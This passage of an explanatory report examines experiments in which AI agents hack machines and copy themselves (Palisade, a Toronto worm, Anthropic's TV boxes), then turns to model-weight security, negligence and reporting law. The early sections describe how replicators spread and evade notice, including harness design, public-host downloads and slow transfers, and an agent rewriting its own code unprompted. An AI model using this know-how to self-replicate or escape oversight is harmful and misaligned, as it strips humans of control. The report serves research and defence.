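Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could keep spreading on their own. They rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on the first. Without further help, it copied itself to the second machine, that copy copied itself to the third, and the next did the same to the fourth. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total. In repeated laboratory tests with the larger Qwen model, the second step succeeded 9% of the time and the third 6%.

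Copies can still multiply at a low success rate if each one can keep trying. A copy needs more than three attempts, on average, to produce more than one successor at a 33% success rate, and about 17 at 6%. Each attempt takes time and gives defenders another chance to notice.

Palisade also published a simulator that assumes an unlimited supply of vulnerable machines. In it, an agent based on Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. That is a doubling roughly every 53 minutes. Palisade called the figure an upper limit. It is a very generous one, because reaching it would require every machine to have a similar flaw and a chip powerful enough to run the model, and the agent would need to know where to find each machine.

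### The Toronto worm

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a team led from the University of Toronto (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues) built an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and household or industrial devices. They released their worm on it 15 times, letting it run for seven days each time. The worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics chip.

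On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chain had seven generations of copies. In the average run, the number of infected machines doubled roughly every day and a half, although growth must have slowed as the worm ran out of easy targets.

Of the average of 20.4 machines the worm reached, only those with a suitable graphics chip received the model's weights. On the others, the worm installed only the agent, which sent its requests to a model elsewhere in the network. At the start of each run, the model ran on machines outside the target network, which represented earlier victims. Even a small camera can therefore help spread a model that it could never run. The worm depends on finding enough machines with graphics chips, but it has no central server that defenders could turn off.

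Guan and colleagues' main advance was a worm that planned an approach for each machine, and changed it after a failure, instead of carrying a fixed list of attacks. WannaCry, a worm that hit hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, relied on known flaws, and installing the right updates protected a machine against it. The Toronto worm could read newly published security notices, which let it use three flaws that became public only after the developer had trained the model. One update may therefore close one route into a machine without stopping the worm from trying another.

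Much of the worm's success came from its harness, which broke the job into stages, kept notes on earlier failures, gave the model information it lacked and included ready-made tools for moving and starting copies. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, put the worm's success rate at moving and starting copies at 88%. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B turned fewer than a third of its successful break-ins into working copies. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the ready-made tools probably account for much of the gap. A small model may be more dangerous with a specialised harness than its performance in a general one suggests.

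The test network was also unusually favourable to the worm. Every machine had at least one flaw it could use, and none ran active defences. Guan and colleagues acknowledged that a real company's weak machines would be scattered among well-protected ones. They also deliberately left out features that would hide the worm, so the experiment did not test how well it could avoid detection.

A few times, the agent rewrote parts of its own code after an attempt failed, although nobody had told it to. The researchers had assumed they could not trust any safeguard the agent could reach, so they used controls outside the infected machines to keep the network isolated. They have not released the worm's code to the public, but are arranging access for vetted researchers.

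### Anthropic's TV boxes

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, by William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of its Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They investigated whether an AI system that copies itself could run on cheap household devices. Their three experiments each tested a different part of the self-replication process.

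In the first experiment, they split one model across 15 connected off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that the boxes ran Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight model from Google, at 0.39 tokens a second, so a 100-word answer would take more than five minutes. The experiment shows that about $825 of very weak hardware can run a fairly capable model, if speed does not matter.

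In the second experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, had to get a model running on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. The hardware ranged from small hobbyist boards to Macs, a gaming PC and specialised data-centre chips. An ordinary botnet's programmers have to prepare their software for each type of device, and this result is the study's strongest evidence that AI could take over some of that work.

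The third experiment tested spreading. Anthropic set up eight simulated Android devices on Google's cloud service, and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 directed an agent that started on one of them. In four of five trials, the agent reached all eight devices and set up a working model on each. In the fifth, it reached seven.

GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on each simulated device. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* incorrectly describes this as GLM-5.2 copying itself. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the devices. The researchers had left a way into every device, so the agent did not have to break in. No other open-weight model they tested completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

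Nobody has therefore shown all the parts working together on household devices, because the model that could spread was too big to run on them and the smaller models did not spread reliably. Bailey also objected to the word "self-replicating" because he thought a real AI botnet would put a small program on most devices and have it take instructions from elsewhere, much as the Toronto worm did on machines without a graphics chip. That would change the technical description more than the danger, since the botnet would still control the infected devices.

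Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told AFP that the findings were unsurprising and matched similar research, but that nobody had independently verified Anthropic's work. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public soon after publishing the work, and Engadget raised the possibility that the warning was partly marketing. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests AI models, thought it more likely that AI companies were worried about one another's recklessness.

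### Speed, scale and the end-of-2026 projection

Anthropic estimated that, at the speed of its TV boxes, Qwen3.5-9B would take 28 to 51 hours to set up a model on a new device. The larger Gemma model would take 71 to 150 hours, or roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens at 0.39 tokens a second. By comparison, an ordinary worm can start running within seconds of entering a machine it was built for.

Copying to the first device of each kind may take the longest. Engadget reports that in Anthropic's tests, copies of a model could leave notes for their successors, which then got better at the set-up. Tom's Hardware suggests that attackers could use ordinary code for routine steps and call on a model only when something unexpected happened. This hybrid could spread much faster than the estimates imply, though it would also be closer to existing botnets.

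Even a successful replicator would gain only modest computing power. A botnet the size of Kimwolf could run about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model, with 15 devices sharing each copy. Anthropic calculated that the copies together would produce about as much text as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. Tom's Hardware points out that a few servers with previous-generation chips could produce more.

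Tom's Hardware adds that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of an agent's time, even at 28 hours per device. But the agents would work in parallel, so the total amount of work is a poor guide to how long the spread would take. If every infected device could infect another in 28 hours, the 21 doublings needed to reach two million devices would take less than 25 days. A model that needs 15 machines to run would spread far more slowly.

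In September, Amodei suggested that within a year or less AI might hijack "the entire internet" with "a persistent botnet", according to The Korea Times. Anthropic's experiments do not come close to supporting that. But a botnet's computing power is a poor measure of the harm it can do. Mirai caused its damage by sending traffic, which did not require a language model.

Anthropic projected that a model with at most 30 billion parameters could reach the necessary ability by the end of 2026. It based this on how quickly small models had risen on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. There is no sign yet that the projection has come true. In its later article, Engadget still treated self-replicating small models as a future prospect, and Canal said he would not have started to worry seriously until the summer of 2027.

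In a narrower sense, small models had passed this point before Anthropic made its projection. Palisade's Qwen3.6-27B, which has fewer than 30 billion parameters, copied its own weights across three machines in May. But those machines had data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory. A model could therefore meet Anthropic's projection for general ability and still be far too slow to spread between TV boxes. A more useful test would be whether a small model can run on household devices, get into others that haven't been left open, and keep doing so.

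### Easy targets and noisy files

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in testing companies' defences, compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly". He accepted that the research was valuable and probably the first of its kind, but expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. His objection applies at least as strongly to Anthropic's open devices and to the Toronto network, where every machine had an exploitable flaw.

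The experiments therefore do not measure how often a replicator would succeed against ordinary machines, but they do show that once the defences fail, the remaining steps no longer need a person. Household devices are often closer to the weakly defended targets in these tests than to a well-run company network. Chandrasekaran said that security on thermostats and home cameras had historically been very weak.

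O'Reilly's other objection is the size of the files. He asked how much "noise" an attacker would make by sending 100 GB through a company's network for every new machine. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* made the same point and thought a model as powerful as Mythos could not feasibly copy itself because of the resources it would need.

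This argument is strong for large models in company networks but weaker for small models on home computers. Qwen3.5-9B takes up about 4.5 GB at 4 bits per weight, not much more than the file Chrome had put on many people's computers without their noticing. A replicator could also download the weights from a public site. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent chose on its own to download the model from Hugging Face, where a request for a popular file looks like thousands of others.

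A model divided between devices would be easier to notice, because the devices have to exchange data constantly while it runs, and television boxes in separate homes ordinarily have no reason to do that. TechRadar reports that Anthropic saw an advantage for defenders, because a replicator that copies itself faster is easier to detect. Sending a 4.5 GB file at one megabit a second, for example, would attract less attention but take ten hours, which leaves more time for someone to remove the sender.

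Mirai gives some idea of how fast removal can be. NDTV reports that when internet providers notified infected customers and restricted their connections, they cleared 92% of infections in 14 days, compared with 74% without notification. If removal happened at a steady rate, that is about 42% of the remaining infections every three days, compared with 25%. At those rates, the imaginary replicator that doubles every three days would have about 5 copies after 30 days with notification and restricted connections, and about 57 without notification.

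At that rate, providers would stop any replicator that needed more than about 92 hours (3.8 days) to double. Some of Anthropic's set-up times for Gemma are above this limit and some are below it, while those for Qwen3.5-9B are well below it. None of these times include searching for a vulnerable device or recovering from a failed attempt. If only one attempt in three succeeded, as with Qwen3.6-27B in Palisade's tests, the fastest estimate of 28 hours would become 84 hours per new copy, just within the limit, and an estimate of 51 hours would become 153 hours, well over it.

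## Carelessness, precautions and legal duties

A replicator spreads through machines left unprotected, and several of the leaks also began with a skipped step or a broken promise. Some of these lapses were careless, and others were closer to bad luck. Carelessness means failing to take a reasonable precaution against a foreseeable loss. A developer is not careless if it misses an attack that nobody could have expected, or if it rejects a precaution that would cost far more than it could save.

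### Weighing the cost of a precaution

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this idea as a formula, in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. He compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. Someone who skips a precaution is careless if:

B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

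Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of a company's software releases has a 1 in 500 chance of including private source code by mistake, and that such a leak would cost $5 million. An automatic check costs $400 per release and catches 90% of these mistakes, which lowers the chance of a leak by 0.18 percentage points and the expected loss by $9,000 per release. That is more than 22 times what the check costs, so the company would be careless to skip it.

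A second check by a person costs $2,000 and catches 90% of the leaks the first one misses. After the first check, only one release in 5,000 would still leak, so the second would save an average of $900 per release, and the company can reasonably do without it. If a leak would cost more than about $11 million, the company should do both checks.

The formula is much harder to apply to a model's weights because nobody knows L, the size of the loss. Suppose a $5 million precaution cuts the yearly chance of theft from 1% to 0.5%. The precaution is worth $50,000 a year if a theft would cost $10 million in lost business, but $50 million a year if the stolen model would help someone cause a $10 billion disaster. Testing the model narrows this range only partly. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show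 that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe.

Much of the loss may also fall on strangers. A company that considers only its own interests will ignore their losses, although Hand's test counts them. If a leak would cost the company $1 million and other people $9 million, a $500,000 precaution that makes the leak ten percentage points less likely reduces the company's expected loss by only $100,000, but reduces the total expected loss by $1 million. Lawsuits can make the company pay for harm to others, but only if the victims can trace the harm to the leak. Someone who loses money to a well-written scam message cannot tell which model wrote it.

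The burden of a precaution, B, can also fall on people other than the developer. When a developer refuses to share a model, researchers lose the chance to study it, and that loss should be counted in B.

California's legislators similarly wrote, in the findings that open SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI models, that safety depends partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). That passage explains the law's purpose but does not itself create a duty.

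### Who was careless

A recipient who forwards weights against the developer's terms bears most of the blame for the leak, because keeping the promise would have taken almost no effort. The developer shares the blame if it could have prevented the leak at a reasonable cost. In the letter about LLaMA published by the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, the senators asked what assessment Meta had made of the risk that the model would reach unauthorised people, and whom it had consulted. With forty recipients and the invented leak rate of 0.5% each, the chance of at least one leak was 18%. If Meta could have removed that risk with a $1 million sandbox, the spending would have been justified if a leak would cause losses above about $5.5 million, provided researchers could still do their work in the sandbox.

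Mistral had more warning than Meta, because LLaMA had leaked ten months before Miqu. But an expensive precaution would have made little sense for a model that was already out of date.

The leak of Claude Code's source is a clearer case of carelessness. The missing precaution was one line in a settings file, and Anthropic could have foreseen the mistake because it had reportedly made much the same one a year earlier. The makers of Bun, the bundler, contributed a little through its default settings, but Anthropic chose Bun and published the package. Blaming the employee who missed the step would be less useful, because a process that depends on someone remembering a manual step will eventually fail. The people who downloaded the package as customers did nothing wrong.

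The operators of the exposed Ollama servers bear most of the blame. Restoring Ollama's safe default takes about a minute, so leaving a server open was careless even if the likely loss was only some electricity. It was far more careless if the model had access to private documents. Ollama's developers could perhaps have required a password whenever someone opened the program to the network. The companies that had published the models could do almost nothing to prevent the exposure. Strangers who knowingly used someone else's server are to blame for that use.

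Google kept control of Gemini Nano, so the question about Chrome is whether Google took enough care with other people's computers. Each owner's loss was usually small, but if 1% of 100 million owners each paid $2 for the extra data, they would lose $2 million together, while a request for consent costs very little to add. The strongest argument against asking is that many people would refuse or ignore the request and lose the model's scam detection. That is a reason to explain the request clearly, but it doesn't justify downloading the model without asking. Owners who never learned of the model file bear no blame for leaving it on their computers. An intruder who misuses the model is mainly responsible for the harm, though Google added to the risk.

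A developer that deliberately publishes weights can still be careless in deciding to do so. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers attack their own model before release, for example by training it on harmful material, because testing the original version shows only the minimum an attacker could get from it. OpenAI did this before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Zhang reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risks. Skipping such an attack test for a model that capable would be careless, because testing costs little compared with training and the developer cannot withdraw the weights afterwards. If the developer tests properly and has good reason to publish, most of the blame for later misuse passes to those who remove the safeguards and those who use the altered model to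 do harm.

### What each precaution stops

Keeping fewer copies of a model's weights, and giving fewer people access to them, helps prevent both leaks and theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) urged developers to do both as an immediate priority. If each person with access has an independent 0.05% chance of leaking a model, cutting their number from 2,000 to 50 reduces the chance of at least one leak from about 63% to 2.5%. Some of the experts consulted for the report thought that weights could not be secure unless only a few dozen people had access, while others considered such a small number impractical or unnecessary.

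A developer also needs to know where copies of its model weights are. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), companies that sign up keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, with alerts when someone copies the weights to an unmanaged device. A register could help a developer find a forgotten backup before someone else does, though it would not have stopped the LLaMA leak.

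Limiting the rate of outbound data can slow the theft of model weights because the files are large. At one megabit a second, a one-terabyte file takes about three months to transfer, while the same connection can carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second. A developer could therefore answer customers and still slow a theft enough to notice it. The limit works less well for a small model, since a 4 GB file would transfer in about nine hours. A very busy service would also need a faster connection, which would speed up a theft. Nevo and colleagues report a heated debate over whether such limits can work without seriously restricting legitimate use.

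Package checks stop accidental publication. Listing the files to include is safer than listing the files to leave out, because a file that nobody thought of stays private if it has to be listed to be published. The release system can also stop a release if the package suddenly grows, as the Claude Code package did when it gained a 59.8-megabyte source map. These checks don't stop an employee from deliberately sending a file elsewhere.

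Vendor audits look for weaknesses at hosting companies, contractors and other suppliers, and might find, for example, that contractors share accounts or keep their access after a project ends. In the Mythos Preview case, however, one of the intruders reportedly had valid credentials for evaluation work. An audit might not have revealed that person's intentions, but narrower permissions could have limited what the person could access.

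Safe defaults protect people who never look at the settings, and would have prevented the exposure of Anthropic's draft web pages. They don't help when someone deliberately changes the settings, as many Ollama operators did.

### Marking each recipient's copy

A developer can also trace leaks by giving each recipient a slightly different copy. One method is to mark the weights with tiny changes, too small to affect the answers, in a pattern that identifies the recipient. If each mark has two possible forms, six marks can distinguish up to 64 recipients, and eleven can distinguish 2,048. The developer would repeat each mark many times so that the pattern survives some damage. If a copy appears online, the developer compares it with the original to find the pattern.

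Quantisation can round such small changes away, and two recipients can compare their files to find where the copies differ. The developer can instead train each copy to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. That mark may survive rounding better because it does not depend on the exact value of any one weight, but further training can weaken it. Tse and colleagues note that such marks are harder to maintain when people have the weights than when they can use the model only through an API.

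A mark works mainly as a deterrent, since a recipient who expects to be found out is more likely to be careful. It does not prevent copying the file. Because it shows which copy leaked but not who leaked it, the developer could wrongly accuse a laboratory whose file an intruder had stolen.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer gives a model to a few people first and widens access as it learns more about the risks. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, which co-wrote their framework, did this with GLM-5.3. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave other users access through an API, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

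The framework links this choice to three risk levels. The developer can publish the weights if the risk remains broadly acceptable even after someone has modified the model. It should use restricted or staged access if the risk is tolerable only with further protection, and suspend the release if the risk is unacceptable.

Staged release is valuable only if the developer is prepared to stop, and its last chance to stop comes just before it publishes the weights. The early stages are safer if nobody outside the developer receives a copy of the weights.

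### What still helps after a leak

After cancelling leaked credentials, a developer can check its records to see what the intruder did. If model weights leak, registers of copies and limits on outbound data may protect the remaining copies but have no effect on the leaked one. An identifying mark in the leaked copy can still help trace the source of the leak. Takedown requests can reduce casual downloads, and warnings can protect people from fake or tampered versions.

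Filtering the training data continues to work in every copy of a model. Most other protections have to come from someone other than the developer. For example, a bank can warn its customers about a new kind of fraud. Tse and colleagues likewise expect that if a published model turns out to be too dangerous, the response will shift to the wider group of organisations that host, modify and use it.

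### RAND's five security levels

Nevo and colleagues identified about 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights, and noted that an attacker usually needs only one weakness. They defined five security levels by the strength of the attacker each should probably stop. Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of added protection |
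|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic staff training, commercial security software |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying harder, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
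| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

SL4 also includes confidential computing, in which a chip protects data even while processing it, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot easily read the weights.

In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought SL5 was not yet achievable. They thought the missing technology might take about five years to develop and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies. Most of their urgent recommendations seemed feasible within about a year, but no developer had fully implemented all of them. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

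The levels describe how well a developer protects the weights it keeps. A company could store its own copy at SL4 but give copies to forty laboratories that store them at SL1, and an attacker would then target one of the laboratories.

It is hard to tell which levels developers had reached by late 2026. No leading developer appears to have published an outside audit that places it at a particular RAND level. Nevo and colleagues did not intend the levels as a formal standard, so a company that claims one is judging itself unless outsiders test it. Some companies use other scales, such as the one Anthropic introduced in 2023, whose numbers do not correspond to RAND's. Companies also have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret, and both SB 53 and the European code allow them to remove such details from the documents they publish.

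SL3 has nevertheless become a common target. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asks for at least SL3 in a sample safety framework for developers. Under the European Commission's code, signatories should expect outside attacks by roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access. The code also covers insiders, so its attackers are much the same as those at SL3. Setting SL3 as a target does not show that a company has reached it, and SL3 does not guarantee protection against the governments most interested in stealing a leading model.

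### Duties under European and American law

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their providers must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents without undue delay, and give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. The article has applied since August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

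The Act does not define "adequate" in technical detail. The code of practice supplies much of that detail, but companies can comply in other ways. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the code may influence expectations elsewhere. That could matter in a negligence case, because courts often compare a company's conduct with accepted practice in its industry.

The code's glossary includes accidental model leakage under "insider threats". The measures it lists against those threats include background checks, staff training and sandboxes for models, none of which would reliably catch a wrong setting in a release tool. The alerts about copying to unmanaged devices are more likely to catch an accident. All these protections concern unreleased weights, so they do not help a developer that has already published its model.

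California's SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework for their most advanced models. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, notes that the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations.

The Californian law requires developers to publish a report on a new model before or when they deploy it, but giving the model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. A developer could therefore share weights with many outside evaluators without first publishing that report.

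New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish how they handle severe risks and to report certain incidents.

### Which leaks developers must report

Signatories of the European code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, even if nobody was injured. Such breaches explicitly include the exfiltration of weights, which the code defines as an unauthorised actor or the model itself accessing the weights or transferring them from secure storage. Signatories must then update their report at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

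In California, a developer must report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their exfiltration, only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer then has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Property damage alone is reportable only in a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack by the model that causes more than $1 billion in damage. New York's final law has the same injury condition for leaked weights but generally gives the developer 72 hours.

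| Event | European code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies weights, with no injury | Report within 5 days | No report | No report |
| The same theft leads to an injury | Report within 5 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours |
| An approved recipient passes weights on, with no injury | Unclear | No report | No report |
| Strangers use a hosted model without causing harm | Only if the breach is serious | No report | No report |
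| A developer accidentally publishes its harness | Probably no report | No report | No report |
| A rival trains a model on the answers | Probably no report | No report | No report |

It is unclear how the code applies to the recipient's leak, because the recipient had permission to hold the weights and the file may have left an ordinary laboratory computer. On a broad reading, the strangers who then obtained the file are unauthorised actors. A cautious developer would report the leak. A signatory may also have to update its risk report on the model after a near miss that falls short of a serious incident, if the near miss undermines the reasons for accepting the risk.

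The American condition makes little sense as an early warning. A leaked file can reach a thousand people within a day, while an injury might follow months later. A law that requires a report only after an injury gives the authorities no time to prepare. Legislators may have wanted to avoid many reports of minor incidents, but the theft of a leading model's weights would not be minor.

All three regimes also exclude smaller models. SB 53 covers only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations, roughly 0.5% of the threshold. Meta would therefore not have to report a LLaMA leak in California today, even if someone were hurt.

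### Copyright and trade secrets

In 2023 the senators asked Meta for any copyright takedown notices it had sent about LLaMA, as evidence of what it had done to limit the damage. Such notices are fast and cheap because they don't require a court case, but the sender needs a copyright claim, and it is unsettled whether model weights can be copyrighted.

American copyright requires a human author, but a training algorithm calculates a model's weights. A developer can argue that its staff made creative choices about the data and the model's design, but nobody chose the individual numbers, and the staff's choices may be too remote from them. A developer has a much stronger claim to source code written by people, though it may have trouble claiming the parts that a model wrote. Websites often remove a file before these questions are settled, so a takedown notice can work even if the copyright claim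 is doubtful.

Trade-secret law suits private weights better than copyright does. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The developer does not have to show that anyone wrote the weights creatively. It can seek damages from a thief or from a recipient who broke a promise of confidentiality, and it can ask a court to stop someone who knew, or should have known, that the file was stolen. A company that shared its weights widely without confidentiality terms may therefore suffer a leak and then lose the lawsuit over it.

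The protection weakens as the file spreads. After a secret becomes widely known, the person who leaked it can still owe damages, but a court is less likely to stop a stranger from using it. It is unclear how many downloads it takes for weights to lose their secrecy, or whether someone who finds them on a popular website should know that they were leaked.

Distillation is even harder to fit into either area of law. The student model contains no copied file, and trade-secret law generally allows people to learn how a product works by studying it. Training on the answers may break the terms of service, which would give the developer a contract claim against the account holder. Using false accounts or extracting hidden reasoning could strengthen a trade-secret claim, but it is uncertain how courts would treat either. All these claims require a defendant whom a court can reach, and nobody has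 publicly identified the person who leaked LLaMA.
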